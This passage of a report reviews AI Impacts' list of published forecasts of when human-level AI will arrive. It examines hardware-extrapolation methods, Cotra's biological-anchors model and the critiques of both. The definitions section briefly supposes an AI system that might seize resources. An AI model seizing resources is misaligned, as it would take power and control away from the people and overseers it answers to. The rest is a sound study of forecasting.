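# AI Impacts' List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI

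## What the list contains and how it was compiled, 2015 to 2022

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) is a web page that collects 24 published analyses of when machines will match human intelligence. The oldest is from 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good expected such machines around 1993, and the newest are from 2021. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, put the list online on 22 January 2015 and last updated it on 2 November 2022. The page is a bulleted list, with no rankings or averages. Each bullet gives an author, a text and a year, then states the author's estimated date and the reasons for it, usually in one sentence.

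Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. Grace, who still leads its research, has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. AI Impacts traces its origin to an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument. The founders turned to AI when they saw how little anyone had researched or written down about it, given how many decisions, including their own, depended on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, employed Grace part-time. In *An improved “AI Impacts” website*, posted on 11 January 2015, MIRI announced that it had used a donation to rebuild the project's website. The list went up eleven days later.

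Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, gave two premises for collecting forecasts: the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, and existing data and reasoning can improve guesses about them. "Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare," she wrote. Grace (2022) later described how preparations might differ. With five years to go, it makes sense to work out what particular people and companies should do, and to study systems much like the current ones. With twenty years, there is time for slower basic research and for building relationships with institutions. With a hundred, it may be better to improve society's general ability to handle technological risks.

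In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) explained the list by reasoning that anyone who wants to know when human-level AI will arrive would naturally start with the views of people who had already investigated the question. She conceded that the list was short, partly because her group had overlooked worthy entries and partly because too little worthy research had been done.

### What the forecasts are about

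AI Impacts (2014) defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. The group's own discussion shows that this definition leaves a good deal open, especially cost. A machine that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense but would replace nobody. Human-level AI at any price matters for how people will react to it, or for whether such a system might seize resources. The effect on jobs and economic growth depends on human-level AI at a human wage. AI Impacts found it hard to say how long it would take to get from the first to the second.

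AI skills also develop unevenly. If a machine must be at least as good as a person at every skill, it will be far ahead on many skills by the time it reaches human level on the last one. Some of the consequences people expect from human-level AI could therefore arrive before any machine meets the definition.

The authors on the list did not share a definition of human-level AI. Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, meant a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in some technical professions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 1996, estimated the date of a "singularity", the point at which self-improving technology makes change too fast to foresee. Nick Bostrom, in 1997, wrote about superintelligence, an intellect well beyond the human. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, in 2013, modelled how long it would take for a clear sign to appear that human-level AI was close. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two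 of the latest authors, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it matches people at everything.

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The list uses 2029, but AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) gives 2045 in its one-line summary of the book. A careless reader comparing dates could take 2045 as Kurzweil's prediction for human-level AI, which is sixteen years too late.

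A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance, not a prediction that it will arrive in that year. For a group, it is the middle member's answer. A median doesn't show how wide the range of likely dates is. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a page AI Impacts kept updating until 2024, lists these figures for a 2023 survey of AI researchers: a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. On the list, Fallenstein and Mennen, Richard Sutton and Cotra gave medians. Shane Legg gave an expected date, which is an average weighted by probability. A few very late possibilities can pull such an average well past the median.

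### The rule for inclusion

To be listed, an entry must make a claim about when human-level AI "(or a similar technology)" will exist and give substantial reasoning for it. AI Impacts admits that "substantial" is subjective and describes the standard as "a fairly low bar with some emphasis on detail, novelty, and expertise". The bar is low in practice too, as the list includes not only books by Kurzweil and Bostrom but also a video by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss and a text by Dani Eder titled "Re: The Singularity".

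AI Impacts leaves arguments that AI is impossible off the list, although it grants that they are technically about timelines. This is a sensible way to keep the page on its subject, but it excludes "never" as an answer to the question of when. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, told participants in its 2011 survey that they were free to answer "never". Anyone who treats the list as a sample of informed opinion will therefore miss the most sceptical views.

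Three borderline cases show how AI Impacts applied the rule. It left out Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kapor had made a bet with Kurzweil about machine intelligence and published his reasons, but he was so vague about timing that AI Impacts could not tell whether he thought AI would ever come. It included Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, although his 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near" gives no date and only disputes Kurzweil's date of 2045. It also included a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. The essay argues that the timing of AI is uncertain because surveys are unreliable, hardware trends reveal little without knowing how software will progress, and software may advance in jumps.

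The different treatment of Kapor and Allen seems to rest on their reasoning, since betting against a date, as Kapor did, also amounts to saying "not by then". Allen argued that brain science and AI were moving too slowly to deliver the necessary software by 2045, which is a claim about time even though he proposed no rival date. Including Muehlhauser stretches the rule further, because it requires counting "nobody can say with much confidence" as a claim about when. His inclusion is probably still right. Without him and Allen, nearly everyone on the list would be there for having proposed a date or a probability, and the list would give a poorer picture of the argument.

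AI Impacts describes the list as covering most of the substantial analyses it knew of, and people with ties to the group wrote several of them. AI Impacts is based at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Muehlhauser directed. Kokotajlo is a past contributor to AI Impacts. Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that has funded AI Impacts. This overlap is partly because few people did this kind of work. In a report for Open Philanthropy, an author who had followed the "small field" closely since 2011 credited Grace and Christiano with much of its best recent work. Still, the list covers this circle's work more thoroughly than work from elsewhere.

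### Surveys, public statements and written analyses

AI Impacts sorted other people's predictions into three collections. The first holds surveys, in which many people answer the same question, usually without giving reasons. The second is the MIRI dataset, discussed later in this report, which holds public statements that need a date but no supporting argument. The third is the list, which holds written analyses collected mainly for their reasoning.

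Surveys of any size never appear as entries on the list. They are included only where an author used them as evidence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* bases its cautious conclusion on expert surveys and interviews, while Muehlhauser cites surveys to argue against trusting them.

The categories are not fully distinct. Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers one at a time and recorded their detailed thoughts, with dates. AI Impacts usually classes these interviews as surveys, but its overview of all the predictions (AI Impacts, 2015) counts them as individual statements. A hurried reader of the same overview could make a worse mistake and think the list is more than fifty times its real length, because figures for a database of 1,300 public predictions appear directly under a link to the list.

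### Two versions, and no change since 2022

The list exists in two versions with the same title. The older one, on AI Impacts' original website, has 21 entries, the last of which is Sutton's from 2015. The newer one, on the AI Impacts wiki, has 24 because it adds Cotra's 2020 draft report and the 2021 analyses by Kokotajlo and Davidson. Otherwise, the two are nearly word for word the same. AI Impacts added full titles for two entries and corrected a spelling, but it changed none of the dates in the original 21 summaries.

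The list has nothing from 2016 to 2019, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came to dominate AI research. AI Impacts does not explain the gap on the page. Perhaps few people published reasoned forecasts in those years, or perhaps AI Impacts was not looking for them. Grace's 2015 remark about shared blame would fit either explanation. The list also has nothing after 2021, and AI Impacts last updated it four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

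In late November 2026, the wiki page's last update was still dated 2 November 2022. The wiki's *Recent Changes* log for its timelines section was empty in December 2025. Visitors cannot add entries because AI Impacts has made the page read-only for them.

AI Impacts has shrunk since October 2023, when it had four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. By late November 2026 it listed all four as past contributors and Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles. It also published fewer blog posts, going from at least eleven in 2024 to one in 2025.

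Much of the effort since the last update has gone into surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, which asked about the pace and effects of AI progress. Grace has led four such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its only post of 2025, on 31 October, AI Impacts promised the results of the fourth survey "soon".

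### The 24 entries

The table lists the entries in order of publication, with dates and grounds as AI Impacts summarises them. "Hardware extrapolation" means projecting when computing power equal to a brain's becomes cheap, and "training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The last column counts from the year of publication. A bound is a date before or after which the author expected the event, or a date by which the author gave it some chance.

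| Author | Year | Basis of the forecast | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | Cheap, fast components or an understanding of language; number of neurons in the brain | 1983–2003, centred on 1993 (range) | 13–33 |
| Moravec | 1978 | Hardware extrapolation | About 1988, if software kept pace | 10 |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Time to a general theory of intelligence, then to a machine | 1996–2050 (range) | 11–65 |
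| Waltz | 1988 | Human-level hardware in 2017, then perhaps 20 years of development | About 2037 | 49 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Largely hardware extrapolation | Before 2023 (bound) | Under 30 |
| Eder | 1993 | Hardware extrapolation; growth of the human population | 2035 | 42 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Hardware extrapolation; hardware that speeds up its own improvement | 2021 | 25 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | None given in the list | First third of the 21st century, as plausible (range) | 4–36 |
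| Bostrom | 2000 | Hardware trends; copying the brain or learning from it | Before 2050, as a serious prospect (bound) | Under 50 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Mostly hardware extrapolation; growing understanding for software | 2029 | 24 |
| Voss | 2007 | Belief that other researchers overlook shortcuts | Before 2017, probably before 2012 (bound) | Under 10, probably under 5 |
| Moravec | 2009 | Hardware extrapolation; comparison with animal brains | Well before 2050 (bound) | Well under 41 |
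| Legg | 2009 | Progress and remaining work in neuroscience and AI | 2028 (expected date) | 19 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Possibility of brain emulation; past success of evolution | More likely than not by 2100 (bound) | Up to 90 |
| Allen | 2011 | Slower brain science and AI progress than Kurzweil assumed | Not by about 2045 (bound) | Over 34 |
| Hutter | 2012 | Hardware extrapolation, with software close behind | Not much later than the 2030s (bound) | Up to about 27 |
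| Fallenstein and Mennen | 2013 | Statistical model of waiting times | About 2073 (median) | 60 |
| Drum | 2013 | Hardware extrapolation | About 2040 | 27 |
| Muehlhauser | 2013 | Doubts about surveys, hardware trends and software | No date | None |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Expert surveys and interviews | A fairly sizeable chance by about 2050 (bound) | About 36 |
| Sutton | 2015 | Largely hardware extrapolation; even odds that software follows within a decade | 2040 (median) | 25 |
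| Cotra | 2020 | Training compute estimated from biology; trends in hardware, spending and algorithms | 2050 (median) | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Training compute of 10^29 operations | Probably before 2040 (bound) | Under 19 |
| Davidson | 2021 | Length of the search so far; time other problems took; inputs to AI | 20% chance by 2100 (bound) | 79 |

Only ten of the 24 entries can be reduced to something like a single year, and some of those need a caveat. Hans Moravec's predicted year, 1988, depended on software keeping up. David Waltz's, 2037, is the sum of a hardware date and the twenty years he thought development might take.

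Converting the other fourteen analyses to single years would misrepresent them. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 for less than thirty years, so 2023 is the latest date he allowed, and a dot at 2023 on a chart would make his forecast look later than it was. Davidson gave a 20% chance by 2100, so his median date falls after 2100, and a dot at 2100 would be too early. Bostrom gave a range in 1997, but added in 2008 that he did not put the probability of superintelligence in that period above one half.

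The entries vary less in their grounds than in their dates. Twelve of the 21 entries in the original version rest at least partly on projections of computer hardware, which fits Grace's rough count of "about half" in February 2015.

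## Forecasts based on computer hardware and the objections to them, 1970 to 2015

Hardware extrapolation assumes that a machine needs about as much computing power as a brain to think like one. Computing power is easy to measure and its price has fallen for decades, so anyone who accepts this assumption can extend the trend to a date. Grace reduced these forecasts to a common method. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, the forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, projects the falling cost of hardware to find the year when enough to match a brain becomes "pretty cheap", and adds a guess at how much longer the software will take.

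In the 1970s this approach was unorthodox. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the opposite view while trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow even at this, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. He spent the next three decades estimating how much faster computers would have to become.

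### Moravec's calculation

The easiest version to follow is in Moravec's Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which AI Impacts lists under 2009. He began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it fairly well and robot-vision programs do similar work.

The retina's circuitry checks about a million small regions of the image for an edge or a movement, each about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. Moravec knew from experience that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one detection, so a computer must carry out a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to do the retina's job. A human brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry. Scaling up by that factor gives 75 million MIPS for the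 whole brain, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

A personal computer of 2008 managed about 10,000 MIPS, which was too slow by a factor of 10,000. Moravec expected closing that gap to take 20 or 30 years. It requires a little over thirteen doublings of computing power at a given price. If each doubling takes eighteen months, as he said it did in the 1980s, the hardware arrives in 2028. If each takes two years, the rate before then, it arrives in about 2035. The yearly doublings of the 1990s would have given 2021. Moravec expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

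All these dates are for a machine at the price of a home computer. Moravec's example was a laptop that sold for $1,099. Grace thought that forecasters chose such low prices to be safe, since nobody doubts that someone would build human-level AI for $1,000. Such a price is better for estimating a latest date than a middle one. At a million dollars, she argued, people would still build it "in a flash", and the difference between the two prices corresponds to around fifteen years, because a thousandfold difference is ten doublings at eighteen months each. If a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the computing power, Moravec's date for a million-dollar machine moves from 2028 to 2013.

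In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec had given a reason for the low price. The biggest supercomputers then cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he thought nobody would use one to make "one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful and inexpensive. Grace's argument is stronger, partly because of a point Moravec made in the same paper. He wrote that a factory could train a robot's programs on a supercomputer and then copy the results into any number of robots. The machine that produces the first copy is therefore worth far more than one worker. Grace suggested replacing the guess about price with a review of what organisations have been willing to pay for large, risky and valuable projects.

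Moravec's forecast moved later mainly because he began to assume a much cheaper computer. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link enough chips to match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By 1998 his estimate was a hundred times higher, and he was forecasting when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, which he expected in the 2020s. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the higher estimate accounts for about ten years of the delay and the lower price for more than thirty.

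### Variants of the argument

I. J. Good's version, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), is the earliest on the list. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and expected an "ultra-intelligent machine" within a few decades. According to AI Impacts' summary, the machine required either good enough components or a good understanding of language, so his forecast did not depend entirely on hardware.

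David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University and the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, based his forecast on a much more expensive machine than Moravec's. *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (Waltz 1988) assumed a price of $20 million, the cost of the most expensive supercomputer then on sale. That would buy five of his company's Connection Machines, which together would have one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If computers became a thousand times faster every ten years, a $20 million machine would match the brain's processing power by 2012. Matching its memory would take until 2017. Waltz used an estimate of 4 × 10^16 bytes for the brain, which would have cost about $20 trillion, but memory prices were falling tenfold every five years, so the cost would fall to $20 million in thirty years.

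AI Impacts summarises the rest of Waltz's forecast as perhaps another twenty years of development, but Waltz was more pessimistic. The twenty years are the time a person takes to reach adult competence, and he thought a machine might need as long to learn. It could start learning only once researchers had given it the right innate structure, and he expected the work on the mind's structure, knowledge and software to run well beyond 2017. He also thought one twenty-year experiment would probably not be enough. 2037 is therefore closer to his earliest date than to his best guess.

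The list also slightly misstates the forecast of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, this time by making him sound more confident. "Less than thirty years" from 1993 would mean before 2023, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might come from AI, computer networks, or close links between people and computers. He relied on the steady trend in hardware for all three routes.

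Eliezer Yudkowsky added a feedback loop in a 1996 essay. The original is hard to find, but a blog post, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening. In his argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next. The intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, after which speed is, in theory, infinite.

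Yudkowsky wrote that the numbers "match in: 2021", which AI Impacts takes as the date of the singularity. That would put human-equivalent machines in 2017. He could also have meant that hardware would match the brain in 2021, which would put the singularity in 2025. Either way, the calculation assumes that artificial researchers will be ready as soon as the hardware is, with no extra time for developing software. It also treats thinking speed as the only limit on progress, although faster researchers would still have to wait for factories to make new chips. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete.

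Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, both allowed for a delay between sufficient hardware and the software to match. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, quotes Kurzweil as expecting a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020 and the software to follow by 2029. Sutton gave even odds that software would follow the hardware within a decade, and his median date was 2040, which implies that he expected the hardware by about 2030. Of these forecasts, his treats the software delay most clearly because it gives a probability.

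### How much computation does a brain do?

Grace doubted that anyone could answer this well. Researchers do not know which of the brain's activities contribute to its computing. In her deliberately implausible example, some neurons might fire only to keep themselves working, and nobody could tell. They also do not know how much of the detail inside and around each neuron matters.

Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain. The retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, it may do more than the programs Moravec compared it with, and weight may be a poor guide to computing capacity, especially across different kinds of tissue. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec himself called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". His own estimates varied tenfold. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion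 operations a second. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger, and got 100 trillion. Grace suggested repeating the exercise with other parts of the brain, or calculating how much information patterns of firing could carry.

Other methods give much higher figures. Two months after her critique, Grace (2015) compared Moravec's number with estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, or copy its workings in software. They estimated that a model representing individual neurons and their spikes would need 10^18 operations a second, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Moravec, however, was estimating the needs of efficient programs that do what large groups of neurons do, and he accepted that his figure of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron was probably too low to simulate an actual neuron.

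Because hardware improves exponentially, a large error in estimating the brain's computing power produces a smaller error in the forecast date. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by five years, and a factor of 10,000 shifts it by twenty. This helps only if experts' estimates are fairly close, and in 1992 they were very far apart. Vinge described a workshop that August at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, and that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. On the same trend line, the two minorities' estimates were about thirty-five years apart, and Vinge thought that if the second was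 right, the singularity might never come.

The hardware trend has held up better than the estimates of the brain. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a pattern that people extend without a model of its causes. They still found it hard to imagine a plausible history in which it would have failed without the collapse of technological civilisation, though they thought it might depend on a free market. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, engineers predicted that progress would end, and that it then sped up.

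### Trading software against hardware

Even with a perfect measurement of the brain, the method would face a harder problem, because it treats brain-level hardware as a threshold that AI must reach before software matters. Grace pointed out that different mixtures of hardware and software can often produce the same performance, and used the board game Go as an example.

The programs she compared choose moves by simulating possible continuations of the game, so more hardware allows more simulations and stronger play. MoGo was among the best programs of its time and FatMan was a weak one. MoGo running 64 simulations could reach the same Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, as FatMan running 1,024. MoGo's better software was therefore worth up to sixteen times as much hardware, though probably less, because each FatMan simulation likely needs less computing than a MoGo simulation.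 A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, or six years of hardware progress at the rate used above.

Grace's general point can be shown on a graph with hardware on one axis and software quality on the other. A curve joins all the combinations that are just good enough for human-level AI. The human brain is the point where evolution reached the curve, but engineers could reach it at a different point. They will need less hardware than a brain if their software is better than evolution's, and more if it is worse.

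Brain-equivalent hardware could still be a good guide in two cases. First, someone with no idea whether engineers will do better or worse than evolution can reasonably use the brain as a middle estimate, with a wide margin on both sides. Second, if saving a little hardware takes a lot of clever programming, good and bad programmers will need roughly the same amount of hardware, and human-level AI will arrive at about the same time whatever the quality of their work. But if a little cleverness saves a lot of hardware, the date will depend on their skill. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either possibility, and concluded that the chance of human-level AI appearing around the time of brain-level hardware was only "moderately elevated".

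Moravec and Grace drew opposite lessons from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec saw this as support for his estimate, because Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as strange as chess. That fraction is weak evidence, because Moravec had not measured it independently and a different result would have suggested a different fraction. Grace argued that computers matched people at chess well before they had brain-level hardware because people can program a chess player more efficiently than evolution did. Grace added that evolution did not obviously design the brain for AI research either, so a machine might also manage that with less hardware.

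In 2015 Grace had seen data on trade-offs between hardware and software only for parts of chess and Go. Paul Christiano later supplied more in a comment on a 2021 essay by Yudkowsky. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have won the title with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the old program's computing by far more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But software looked much more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program could not make good use of so much extra computing power. So the trade-off curve may be steep in some places and flat in others, and a forecaster would need to know which part applies to human-level AI.

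### The software objection

The last quantity in the recipe, the time needed for software, is a guess, and the forecasters guessed very differently.

| Author | Brain-level hardware | Time allowed for software |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1978) | About 1988 | None, if software kept pace |
| Waltz (1988) | 2017 | A long period of design, then about 20 years of learning |
| Vinge (1993) | No single date | Until hardware is well beyond the brain's |
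| Yudkowsky (1996) | 2017 or 2021 | None |
| Kurzweil (2005) | About 2020 | About 9 years |
| Sutton (2015) | About 2030, by implication | An even chance of 10 years or less |

Paul Allen, David Chalmers and Luke Muehlhauser all thought the forecasts failed because of this guess. Allen, who complained about slow progress, was disputing Kurzweil's belief that the understanding needed to write the software was growing exponentially, as hardware was. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, was sceptical of hardware extrapolation because the algorithms seemed so difficult. He still expected AI within centuries on conservative assumptions, since evolution had produced intelligence once and people might, if all else failed, emulate a brain. Muehlhauser worried about sudden jumps in software, which could bring the date forward as easily as a missing idea could delay it.

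Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made the sharpest version of the objection, attacking a kind of forecast he had once made himself. He argued that the timing of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms advances, and how much computing power AI would need at each level of that knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a smooth graph, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the prediction.

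Moravec answered that software does follow hardware. At 1 MIPS, computers could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made rules when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. In *Ripples and Puddles* he called it "preposterous" to think that existing computers were fast enough for sensing and lacked only the right concepts, given how much raw data eyes and ears take in. He conceded that the same view could seem plausible for reasoning. This is a large concession, because nearly all his examples come from perception, while Chalmers was worried about the algorithms for intelligence in general. Moravec had also opened *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* by admitting that after thirty years of vastly better computers, human performance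 in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay also defended Moravec. The writer gwern argued that Moravec had mostly forecast hardware, which he treated as a prerequisite for the real work, without saying how long that work would take. Christiano agreed, and thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Yudkowsky had claimed that Moravec predicted strong AI in 2010. As far as Christiano could tell, this claim came from a sentence in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, where Moravec said only that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

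The researcher Carl Shulman offered the other defence, which did not depend on Moravec. He wrote that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. Faster computers also help researchers find better software by letting them run more experiments. He concluded that hardware deserves the most attention in a forecast, alongside labour and time. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, replied that slow growth in labour does not mean that algorithms stood still. She asked whether any amount of computing power could let a chatbot built like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

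It plainly could not, but that does not refute Shulman. The disagreement is about whether good algorithms turn up soon after the hardware that makes them worth having. If they do, a hardware date is a fair guide to an AI date. If some of them need ideas that faster computers do little to help researchers find, the wait could be any length. Moravec's examples and Shulman's figures support the first view for AI progress so far. Neither provides the number of years to add for human-level AI, which the recipe needs to produce a date.

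### Forecasts that did not start from hardware

Three authors on the list estimated the progress of ideas directly. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, expected a general theory of intelligence to take one to fifty years and a machine based on it to take another ten or fifteen. Peter Voss forecast a very short time because he believed other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reviewed what neuroscience and AI had achieved and what remained to be done. In 2012 he kept the estimate of 2028 that he had made three years earlier.

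These forecasts avoid the problem of measuring the brain, but they have no trend line to rely on instead. Voss's depended almost entirely on his opinion of his rivals' methods. Legg's has more support, though another expert could review the same research and reasonably conclude that the remaining work would take twice as long. Solomonoff was the most candid about this uncertainty. His fifty-year range for the theory alone is wider than the thirty-five years that separated the two minorities at the 1992 workshop.

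## Forecasts based on training compute and on waiting times, 2013 to 2021

Hardware extrapolation estimates when a computer will be powerful enough to run a mind. By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks, whose main expense is not running them but training them beforehand, when a program adjusts billions of internal numbers (parameters) until the network performs well. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Training also replaces much of the work that Moravec and his successors had left to future programmers. A forecast of when someone can afford enough training therefore covers part of the software delay that these earlier forecasters had to guess.

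Ajeya Cotra developed this idea in a draft report of more than 200 pages. She asked when an AI project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies were run. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media.

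### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Since the brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, she asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described her answers in a 2022 guide to her report.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain does from birth to age 32, about a billion seconds. At Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second, the total would be 10^23, roughly what GPT-3 had already used. Cotra settled on a much higher figure, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much on average as a nematode,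 a tiny worm.

For three further anchors, Cotra assumed a neural network with the brain's processing power and estimated how much data it would need. That amount depends on the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This might be one sentence for a true-or-false question about a sentence, but it could be months of experience for a skill such as running a long project. Cotra measured horizons in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing power, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

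| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All anchors far too low | None | 10% |

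Each anchor covers a wide range, and together they span about 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. The three lowest anchors have 30% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%, so the middle of the combined distribution is near 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

### From a requirement to a date

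The second half of the method estimates when a project could afford that much computation. Cotra projected that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training runs would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

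A rough calculation shows how this leads to a mid-century date. Spending grows by about 41% a year, computation per dollar by 32%, and algorithmic efficiency by perhaps 30%. Together, these increase "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well algorithms use it, about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes 31 years. Cotra's full model also includes the early surge, which shortens this time, and the later ceilings, which lengthen it.

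Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The list gives her estimate as 2050 because she rounded the median to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now set a lower bar for what would count as transformative, thought training on short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. AI Impacts links to the update, but its summary still gives 2050 as her prediction, even though the list was last revised three months after she changed it.

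### Kokotajlo's shortcut

Daniel Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but disputed how much compute transformative AI would require. He asked readers whether anyone would have built it by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that a project that actually used 10^23 FLOP could have used 10^35.

Kokotajlo described five projects that might have succeeded. One was a brain-sized network that played every game in a large online store and also learned to predict text and video. Another was a far larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies dividing up tasks like staff in an office. The others were simulated evolution, automated engineering design, and a search through rough simulations of scanned brains. He thought each would probably work, and put the chance that at least one such effort would succeed at 90%. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. He estimated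 that even 80% would make her median about ten years earlier.

The figure on the list is much lower than 10^35 FLOP. In AI Impacts' summary of the argument, 10^29 FLOP would probably be enough, and someone will probably carry out a training run of that size by 2040. That is a million times GPT-3's compute, and of Cotra's anchors only the lifetime anchor has a median below it. The thought experiment supports this figure only indirectly, because someone could be 90% sure that 10^35 FLOP is enough and still doubt that 10^29 is. Kokotajlo's five projects mostly show what could be done with the larger budget, so the date before 2040 depends on a further judgment that the requirement is near the low end.

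### Is the estimate an upper bound?

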